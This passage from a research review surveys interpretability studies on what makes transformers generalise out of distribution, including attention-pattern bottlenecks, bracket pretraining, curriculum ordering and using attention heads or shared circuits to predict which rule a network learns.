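Individual runs may switch rules abruptly at different times, even though the average curves change gradually. If half the runs followed each rule, the average would be 50% even though no run was halfway between them. Qin and colleagues found oscillations in individual runs with similar settings, which makes abrupt switching more likely.

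Depth also mattered. Most runs at intermediate depths eventually passed 80% OOD accuracy, while the shallowest and deepest networks rarely or never did. Murty and colleagues tracked three properties to find out what distinguished the successful depth. Weight size and attention sparsity increased in all the networks, and only the third property, tree-structuredness, identified the best depth. It measures how closely we can approximate a network's computation on a sentence by combining words into phrases and phrases into larger phrases.

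Networks that failed to generalise still developed internal structures close to the correct parse trees, so a network can apparently represent the structure that the hierarchical rule requires and still get the questions wrong. Similarly, the language models had information about the final digits of two numbers but did not combine it into the final digit of their sum.

### Finding the right attention pattern

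Some of the variation between seeds may arise because the right attention pattern is hard to find. Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, studied Pythia models of five sizes, from 14 to 410 million parameters, with ten seeds of each. In one test, the model had to complete the second copy of a string of digits. All the models with 160 or 410 million parameters learned to do this, but some of the smaller ones never did. Models of the same size learned it at widely varying points in training, though larger models learned it earlier on average.

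When the ability appeared, the probability of the right answer jumped between two neighbouring checkpoints. To test whether attention was responsible, the researchers ran the earlier checkpoint with attention patterns from the later one, leaving the information that the heads could copy unchanged. Replacing the patterns in one head at a time was not enough, because copying a string needs both a previous-token head and a head that finds the earlier copy. Replacing them together in the 16 heads with the largest individual effects recovered most of the improvement.

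This is causal evidence that attention was the last thing missing. It doesn't show that attention was the only obstacle throughout training, because the two checkpoints were adjacent and the rest of the network may have become ready shortly before. The main experiments also used only one prompt per task. When Baherwani and colleagues repeated the copying test on several prompts in the largest model, the ability appeared at different times for different prompts, although the important heads overlapped more than expected by chance.

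They then used artificial tasks to find out what makes an attention pattern hard to learn. In one, the input is 16 bits, and each output bit is the sum, modulo 2, of a fixed set of three input bits. The network must learn which three to attend to for each output bit. Its loss stayed flat for long periods and then dropped suddenly. One such drop occurred when two heads together learned to attend to the right inputs for one output bit. Networks with different seeds learned the output bits in different orders and at different times.

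The hardest patterns used about half of the input bits. This may be because there are more of them to choose from:

| Input bits | Bits that each output depends on | Possible sets |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1 | 16 |
| 16 | 3 | 560 |
| 16 | 8 | 12,870 |
| 32 | 16 | about 601 million |

With 32 input bits, the networks learned almost no pattern within 10,000 steps unless each output depended on one bit or all of them. Longer inputs also delayed learning in a second task, where each cell in a row depends only on three neighbouring cells in the previous row. With 512 cells per row, the networks made no progress in 10,000 steps. When the researchers added a bonus to the attention scores at the right positions, the loss began to fall after about 100 steps, whatever the length. This experiment is stronger evidence for a bottleneck than the Pythia experiment because it changes training itself.

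More attention heads helped on both tasks, possibly because each head is another chance to find the right pattern. More layers helped on the second task but made the first harder to learn, and networks with 8 or 12 layers could not learn it in 10,000 steps. So the best depth depends on the task, as Murty and colleagues' results also suggest.

None of these tasks has a shortcut that gives the right answer on most training examples, so we can't assume that a BERT model fails on swapped subjects and objects because it hasn't found an attention pattern. One could test this on the 100 BERT models by copying attention patterns from a successful model into an unsuccessful one and measuring HANS accuracy. The models all started from the same pretrained weights, so their attention heads may still be similar enough for this to work.

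### Training on brackets before text

If useful attention heads are hard to find, training the network first on an easier task that needs similar heads may help. In *Between Circuits and Chomsky*, Hu, Petty and colleagues (2025) trained language models on artificial bracket languages before training them on text. The best language was k-Shuffle Dyck, in which every bracket must close but pairs may cross, as in "([{])}".

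In a model with 160 million parameters, training on these brackets for 500 steps before training on text lowered the later loss on text and improved grammatical judgements on BLiMP. Training for 500 extra steps on ordinary text helped less, and random strings made the model worse. Strings with the same frequencies of single symbols, pairs and triples as the bracket language also helped less than the bracket language itself, so bracket matching seems to matter. Too much bracket training was harmful. With bracket training first, a model with 1 billion parameters reached the usual final loss after 1.10 billion tokens in total instead of 1.63 billion, or 33% fewer.

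Hu and colleagues then tested whether the model was reusing attention heads formed during training on brackets. After that training, they used Bhaskar and colleagues' pruning method to find the half of the heads that best preserved performance on brackets. They trained the whole network on text, then removed the other half. The pruned network did better on text prediction and grammar tests than networks that kept a random half of the heads or the half less useful for brackets. It did worse than the full network, so the removed heads also contributed.

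This is good evidence that heads important for brackets remained important for text, and it suggests that a later ability can build on earlier components. It is weaker evidence that the heads do the same thing in both cases, since Singh and colleagues found induction heads that stayed in use while the network's strategy changed. Some heads might also become important because of their position or starting weights, regardless of what the network learns first. One could test this by applying the same mask to a network that started with identical weights but trained only on text.

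The benefit may not extend to every ability. Baherwani and colleagues tried bracket training on four seeds of a similar model. The models tended to learn to repeat a word from earlier in the text sooner, but they did not consistently learn to continue a numbered list sooner. Four seeds are too few to estimate the effect reliably when the timing varies so much between runs.

### Choosing early text to speed up a circuit

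*What Should Data Teach?* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) kept the usual training text but changed what the model saw first. The aim was to make the induction circuit develop sooner. The paper divides this circuit into binding (recording the previous token), matching (finding where the current token occurred before) and transport (copying what followed). In ordinary training, binding developed first and matching lagged behind.

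Researchers estimated how strongly each piece of text would affect the components responsible for matching, and moved about 1.2 billion tokens of high-scoring text to the beginning of training. The model then trained on the rest as usual. Scores from a checkpoint where matching was still forming worked better than scores from a finished model, giving 2.6% lower perplexity (a measure of prediction error) after 1.2 billion tokens. So the text that most helps a circuit form may differ from the text that affects it most once it works.

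The order of training examples mattered even when the examples were the same. A model with 160 million parameters was trained first on text that exercised the steps of the circuit together, then mainly on text that exercised matching. This gave lower perplexity overall, and on mathematics and code, than mixing the two kinds of text throughout, but it didn't help on web pages.

Their largest model had about 1.5 billion parameters and trained on 100 billion tokens. When it trained on the selected text first, it passed the ordinary model's final validation result after 82 billion tokens and stayed ahead until the end, so the effect lasted long after the selected text had run out. But loss falls slowly late in training, so reaching the same result 18 billion tokens earlier can correspond to a small difference in prediction quality.

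A faster induction circuit may not make a model less reliant on shortcuts, because copying what followed a word last time is itself a shallow rule for predicting language. Researchers could test this by fine-tuning both versions on MNLI with many seeds and comparing how often, and how soon, they begin to answer HANS correctly.

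## Can early structure predict later generalisation?

Researchers can sometimes tell from a network's attention on familiar data which rule it will follow on unfamiliar data. The best evidence comes from small transformers trained on strings of brackets. There is much less evidence on whether researchers can forecast from an early checkpoint that a network will eventually generalise. Stecher and colleagues predicted from step 1,000 which features would persist, and Aoyama and colleagues predicted when induction heads would begin to form, but neither group predicted whether a model would stop relying on a shortcut.

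### Two rules that fit the same brackets

Li, Wattenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, trained 270 transformers to classify strings of up to 40 round brackets as true or false. Two rules fit the training data perfectly. Both depend on the depth at each position j:

d(j) = opening brackets up to j − closing brackets up to j

The counting rule gives "true" if the string has equal numbers of opening and closing brackets, so that the depth ends at zero. The nesting rule also requires that the depth never falls below zero, so each closing bracket must match an earlier opening one. Half of the training strings satisfied both rules and half satisfied neither.

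The OOD strings satisfy only the counting rule. One example is "()))((":

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bracket | ( | ) | ) | ) | ( | ( |
| Depth | 1 | 0 | −1 | −2 | −1 | 0 |

The depth ends at zero, so the counting rule gives "true", but it falls to −1 at the third bracket, so the nesting rule gives "false". Li and colleagues define OOD accuracy by the nesting rule, so a network that always counts scores 0% and one that always checks nesting scores 100%.

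All 270 networks reached at least 99% accuracy on ID strings, but their OOD accuracy varied widely. Sixty-six scored 0%, 28 scored at least 90%, and only three scored 100%.

### The effects of depth and weight decay

The networks had one, two or three layers. No one-layer network learned the nesting rule, probably because checking it takes two steps. In one possible solution, the first layer flags each position where closing brackets outnumber opening brackets so far. The final position then collects these flags using a second attention layer, which a one-layer network lacks.

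More layers did not always help. Two-layer networks tended towards nesting, with only 2% scoring below 20%. Three-layer networks varied much more, and 20 of the 90 scored below 10%. Murty and colleagues also found that intermediate depths worked best on their language tasks.

Weight decay made networks of the same depth behave more alike, pushing one- and three-layer networks towards counting and two-layer networks towards nesting. Varma and colleagues propose that weight decay favours whichever solution needs smaller weights. If so, which rule needs smaller weights may depend on the architecture. The number of attention heads per layer had no significant effect.

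### A heuristic that appears only on unfamiliar strings

Of the 30 one-layer networks trained without weight decay, 18 answered "true" for OOD strings that began with an opening bracket and "false" for the rest, which matches neither rule. This gives an OOD accuracy of about 55%, because that is the share of OOD strings that begin with a closing bracket.

These networks can't have been using the first-symbol heuristic alone on ID strings. Every properly nested string begins with an opening bracket, but half of the strings that satisfy neither rule do too, so the heuristic would score only 75%.

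Li and colleagues propose that the heuristic comes from a vestigial circuit, which the network learns to suppress on ID strings but not on OOD ones. They have two pieces of evidence:

- None of the 60 one-layer networks trained with weight decay ended up using the heuristic, as we would expect if weight decay removes circuits that have stopped being useful.
- Many one-layer networks that ended up counting passed through a period of about 55% OOD accuracy during training. Li and colleagues saved only five checkpoints per run, but one-layer networks at this level almost always judged by the first symbol at those checkpoints.

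The vestigial circuit remains a hypothesis, because nobody has located its components. A simpler explanation is that the network outputs "true" only if the counts are equal *and* the first bracket is an opening one. Such a network would get every training string right, because every training string with equal counts begins with an opening bracket. On the OOD strings, where the counts are always equal, its output would depend only on the first bracket. This explanation requires one unnecessary condition, which weight decay might remove, and no suppression.

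Li and colleagues plotted OOD accuracy only for checkpoints with at least 99% ID accuracy, so their training curves can't show that a network relied on the first symbol for ID strings at an earlier stage. Better evidence would be a component that the network needs early in training and whose removal at the end makes the network use counting on OOD strings.

### Attention heads that reveal the rule

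To predict the rule from ID data, Li and colleagues examined attention from the end-of-string token, where the network gives its answer. They looked for heads whose attention separates the positions with negative depth from all the others. A head qualified as hierarchical if it did this on at least 80% of the ID strings that contain both kinds of position. Almost all the networks with such a head had at least one of these two types:

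- **Violation-detecting heads** attend more to positions with negative depth. In "()))((", these are positions 3, 4 and 5.
- **Sign-matching heads** attend to negative depths if the string ends at a negative depth, and to the other positions if it doesn't. The example ends at zero, so they attend to positions 1, 2 and 6.

The ID data contain suitable strings because a string with unequal counts can also go below zero. A network that only counts doesn't need to separate these positions, so a head that separates them suggests that the network also tracks nesting.

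Among the 180 two- and three-layer networks, 96% of those with a hierarchical head scored above 50% on OOD strings. Of the networks that scored above 50%, 68% had such a head. A hierarchical head is therefore good evidence that a network follows the nesting rule, but its absence is weaker evidence that the network doesn't.

Li and colleagues also tested predictions on held-out networks. The table gives each predictor's AUC for identifying the networks that follow the nesting rule, where guessing gives 0.5.

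| Predictor | Random networks held out | Every network with one combination of depth and weight decay held out |
|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical head on ID strings | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| Five general attention statistics | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| Depth, width and weight decay | 0.95 | 0.54 |

If researchers have already tested networks trained with the same settings, those settings predict a network's rule better than its hierarchical heads do. The heads are more useful when the settings are new. Prediction on the random split is also easier than it looks, because the split includes one-layer networks, which never have hierarchical heads and never follow the nesting rule.

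The general statistics include the largest attention weight and the share of attention on the last tenth of the string. They are slightly better than hierarchical heads at predicting which rule a network follows, even though computing them requires no knowledge of nesting. But to use them, Li and colleagues had to train a classifier on other networks whose OOD behaviour they already knew. A researcher who understands the two rules could look for hierarchical heads without such examples.

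### The same approach on questions

A revised version of the study adds 79 six-layer transformers trained on Qin and colleagues' question task, where the linear rule moves the first auxiliary verb and the hierarchical rule moves the main clause's auxiliary. These networks differ essentially only in their random seeds, so their training settings can't predict which rule they follow.

Li and colleagues looked for attention heads in the first three layers that attend to the main clause's auxiliary ("does" in "My unicorn does move the dogs that do wait") just before the network begins the question. A head qualified if it put more than 20% of its attention on that auxiliary in at least 80% of in-distribution sentences.

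Fifty-nine of the 79 networks had such a head, and 76% of those favoured the hierarchical rule on out-of-distribution sentences. Of all the networks that favoured the rule, 85% had the head. These figures imply that about 53 of the 79 networks favoured the rule, so finding the head raises the probability that a network favours it only from 67% to 76%. About 40% of the 20 networks without the head still favoured the rule.

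The prediction may be weak because the main clause's auxiliary is always the first auxiliary in the ID sentences. A head that seems to find the main auxiliary may just be finding the first one, which is what the linear rule requires. The bracket data don't have this problem, since tracking depth and counting brackets produce different attention patterns on ID strings.

### Predictive heads that work against the rule

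An attention head may not help a network follow a rule, even if the head's presence predicts that the network will follow it. Li and colleagues tested whether the bracket networks relied on their hierarchical heads by replacing all attention patterns with equal attention to every earlier position. OOD accuracy fell in networks with violation-detecting heads, as we would expect if those heads support the nesting rule. But it rose in networks with sign-matching heads, even though the presence of either type predicts that a network follows the rule. The results were the same when they ablated one head at a time and when they replaced each head's attention with its average pattern.

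This result makes more sense if the network flags negative depths in an early layer and collects the flags in a later one. On "()))((", a sign-matching head attends to positions 1, 2 and 6, so it misses the evidence of a violation at positions 3 to 5. A head that attended equally to all positions would include some of that evidence. The sign-matching head would do little harm on ID strings, because the network can reject those by counting. Nobody has tested this explanation directly. Li and colleagues suggest that sign-matching heads either form as a side effect of learning the nesting rule or malfunction on OOD strings. They doubt that these heads are vestigial, since weight decay makes them more common.

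However, the contrast appeared only when Li and colleagues classified heads by their behaviour on OOD strings. A quarter of the heads that were sign-matching on ID strings became violation-detecting on OOD strings. When they grouped the heads by ID behaviour instead, ablating either type tended to lower OOD accuracy. A researcher with only ID data could therefore predict the rule but not reliably tell which heads support it.

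Ablation on ID strings would not help much either. Equal attention lowered ID accuracy by only 0.6% on average, and its effects on ID and OOD accuracy had a correlation of 0.24, which may be low partly because the ID effects were so small. Li and colleagues suggest that other components compensate for a missing head on familiar strings but become unreliable on unfamiliar ones. Similarly, removing head L4H0 from BERT hurts performance far more on HANS than on MNLI.

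Ablating the heads in the question networks changed OOD accuracy by less than one percentage point on average and left ID accuracy perfect. Those heads seem neither necessary nor harmful, so the reversal in the bracket networks is not a general result.

### Predicting whether a single answer is right

*Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* (Huang, Tao and colleagues, 2025) reached an apparently opposite conclusion, that the most reliable predictors are features the model actually uses. It predicted which individual answers from one pretrained model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, would be right.

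Their main method, counterfactual simulation, requires a hypothesis about how the model solves the task. For example, given "Mary and John went to the shop. John gave a drink to", the model should answer "Mary". One step in the hypothesised algorithm is to work out whether the answer is the first or second name. Researchers find the directions that carry this information by swapping activations between familiar prompts and checking that the answers change as the hypothesis predicts.

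Now suppose that the model answers an unfamiliar version of the prompt with the first name. The researchers copy the position information from that run into a familiar prompt, such as "Alice and Bob went to the shop. Alice gave a drink to". The answer should change from "Bob" to "Alice". They repeat this with k familiar prompts and calculate

score = average probability of the answer that the copied information should produce

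A high score suggests that the model reached its original answer by the usual mechanism, so the answer is probably right. The researchers can calculate the score without knowing the right answer.

Huang and colleagues tested this method on five tasks, each with two kinds of unfamiliar prompt. They compared it with the model's confidence in its answer and with probes trained to recognise right answers. The table gives AUCs for four of the ten tests.

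| Task | What changed | Confidence (best version) | Probe on the prompt's last token | Counterfactual simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who receives the drink | Names from another language | 0.767 | 0.607 | 0.997 |
| Whether a price is within a range | Currency format | 0.631 | 0.627 | 0.856 |
| Recalling facts | Examples in the prompt | 0.739 | 0.858 | 0.931 |
| Multiple-choice exams | Distracting text | 0.770 | 0.694 | 0.810 |

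Counterfactual simulation was the best method in eight of the ten tests. Its advantage was smallest on the exam questions, where researchers know least about the mechanism. These questions cover subjects from abstract algebra to international law, and their only known common structure is the multiple-choice format. On familiar exam questions, confidence scored slightly higher than counterfactual simulation (0.810 against 0.785).

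The results also depend on how the method is implemented. The version that scored 0.856 on prices extracts the answer from the model's text, while a version based on the first few output tokens scored only 0.624. Probes can fail badly on unfamiliar prompts. When the researchers reworded the sentences about names, the AUC of the last-token probe fell from 0.822 to 0.444, which is worse than guessing. The score of a probe on the directions the model uses also fell, from 0.914 to 0.665.

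These findings are compatible with the bracket results because the two studies predict different things. Li and colleagues compared many networks. If learning the nesting rule usually produces a sign-matching head, the head can indicate that a network has learned the rule even if it doesn't contribute to the network's answers. Huang and colleagues compared many answers from one network. An unused feature may still be present when the network makes a mistake, so it is less likely to distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

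### Do shared components predict transfer?

A third approach is to check whether a model uses the same components for a familiar task and an unfamiliar one. In *Extrapolation by Association*, Cai, Lee and colleagues (2025) trained transformers with six layers and six heads per layer to add numbers of up to 16 digits. Networks trained on addition alone failed on longer numbers. When they also learned to subtract numbers of up to 32 digits, some could add numbers of up to about 32 digits. Learning to copy the first number, which doesn't require arithmetic, didn't help them add longer numbers.

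To compare how the networks performed the two tasks, the researchers applied mean ablation to each head and recorded how much accuracy fell on each task. This gives a map of 36 numbers for addition and another for subtraction. The difference between the maps is

average over heads of |drop in addition accuracy − drop in subtraction accuracy|

As training went on, the difference tended to be small when addition worked at nearly the same lengths as subtraction. Related text tasks, such as reversing a string and switching the case of its letters, showed a similar association. Directly comparing where heads attend did not work for these text tasks, so it was more informative to compare which heads matter to each task. There was no association between addition and copying.

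This is evidence that sharing heads accompanies transfer, but it doesn't show that sharing causes it. The maps could also become similar just because the network gets better at long additions. While it still fails at them, no ablation can lower its accuracy much, so a map based on long inputs would differ from the one for subtraction whether or not the tasks share heads. Cai and colleagues also found that transfer varied between random seeds and fluctuated during training, so a single checkpoint may not represent a run well.

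De Varda, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning*, looked for a similar relationship in 13 pretrained language models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. The models solved problems written in digits or in words, such as "44 + 22 =" and "forty-four plus twenty-two equals". For each model and format, the researchers estimated which MLP neurons contributed most to the answer and called the top 1% its circuit. They then calculated

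overlap = neurons in both circuits / neurons in either circuit

| Format | Median accuracy | Average overlap with the circuit for digits | Correlation between overlap and accuracy across models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 87.4% | – | – |
| English | 36.4% | 0.145 | 0.75 |
| Spanish | 17.9% | 0.078 | 0.58 |
| Italian | 6.8% | 0.069 | 0.47 (not significant) |

An overlap of 0.145 means the two circuits share about a quarter of their neurons. Better models may have both more overlap and higher accuracy for some other reason, and 13 models are too few to rule this out. Comparisons within each model are therefore more informative. Models were more likely to answer a problem correctly when they made more use of the digit circuit, with a median correlation of 0.38 in English.

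The method is better at predicting failure than success. When a model barely used the digit circuit, it almost always got the problem wrong. When it did use the circuit, it was more likely to be right but still often failed.

The uncertainty of the model's next-token prediction, a simpler measure, predicted whether answers were right at least as well as use of the digit circuit did. In Llama-3.1-8B, uncertainty accounted for 11.9% of the variation in whether English answers were right, compared with 11.0% for circuit use. In Spanish, the figures were 20.4% and 5.3%. Circuit use still added some information beyond uncertainty in every language.

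De Varda and colleagues also say they can't tell which computations the shared neurons carry out. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* describes such neurons in a similar model as a collection of heuristics. If the same is true here, overlap predicts whether those heuristics carry over from digits to words, not whether the model has learned a general algorithm.

*Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* (Sun, 2025) applies a similar idea to input length. A model that learns a different procedure for each length must eventually run out of capacity, so one that uses the same circuit at every length should generalise better. Sun reports that the consistency of a model's circuits across subtasks predicts several kinds of generalisation.

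For image classifiers, Banerjee, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2026), in *Can Circuit Alignment Predict OOD Generalization?*, compared the circuits for each class of object across different styles, such as photographs and cartoons. Their score is

average similarity of circuits for the same class − average similarity of circuits for different classes

The score uses only the styles seen in training. Across 48 classifiers, its rank correlation with accuracy on a new style was 0.88, compared with 0.73 for accuracy on new images in familiar styles. With only one training style, the correlation was about 0.39 to 0.52. The paper proves that the ranking by this score becomes stable as the number of styles grows, but only assumes that a better score goes with better generalisation. It also describes the out-of-distribution accuracies both as measurements of these classifiers and as figures from a public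 repository, which makes the correlation harder to interpret.

The 48 classifiers all differ in architecture, training method or regularisation, so the result doesn't show that the score could distinguish networks that differ only in random seed, such as McCoy, Min and Linzen's 100 BERT models.

### Forecasting from an early checkpoint

Most of these measurements come from the same network whose behaviour they predict, at the same point in training. Banerjee and colleagues also followed two classifiers during training. Their score and OOD accuracy rose together in one classifier, and both stayed low in the other. The score may help researchers choose among existing checkpoints, but these results don't show that it rises before accuracy does.

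Juneja and colleagues came closer to predicting later generalisation with BERT models fine-tuned on QQP, because models near the edge of the heuristic cluster later drifted towards the generalising one. The nine heads in BERT's heuristic core are less useful because they are present both before and after HANS accuracy rises, so we can't use their presence at an early checkpoint to predict whether it will rise.

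The bracket networks would allow a direct test, because those that settled on the nesting rule often did so long after reaching high ID accuracy. Researchers could look for hierarchical heads as soon as ID accuracy reaches 99%, before OOD behaviour has settled, and use them to predict the final rule. They would need to compare this prediction with one based on OOD accuracy at the same checkpoint. If including the heads doesn't make the OOD-based prediction more accurate, the heads only indicate which rule the network already follows.

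### What might carry over to large models

Li and colleagues' approach depends on having many networks trained on the same task, but a developer usually trains only a few versions of a large model. Li and colleagues also expect random variation and individual heads to matter less in larger models, which would make single heads less informative. They knew both possible rules in advance, whereas researchers rarely have a complete list of the rules that a large language model might have learned.

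Huang and colleagues' method and de Varda and colleagues' predictions for individual problems need only one model. These approaches are more likely to carry over, provided that the model is good at some familiar version of the task. Huang and colleagues' method also needs a tested account of how the model solves it. Both approaches are worth the extra work only if they add enough to confidence and next-token uncertainty, which are much easier to measure and sometimes predict just as well.

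None of these tests on language models shows whether the method can detect a shortcut that works on nearly all familiar examples. If a model relies on word overlap for both MNLI and HANS, it may use the same components on both and still get the HANS pairs wrong. The shared components would then be a sign that the shortcut had carried over. Before using shared components to predict success, researchers would need to show that the circuit used on familiar examples carries out the intended rule. For example, they could change which noun the circuit represents as the subject and check that the model's answer changes accordingly.
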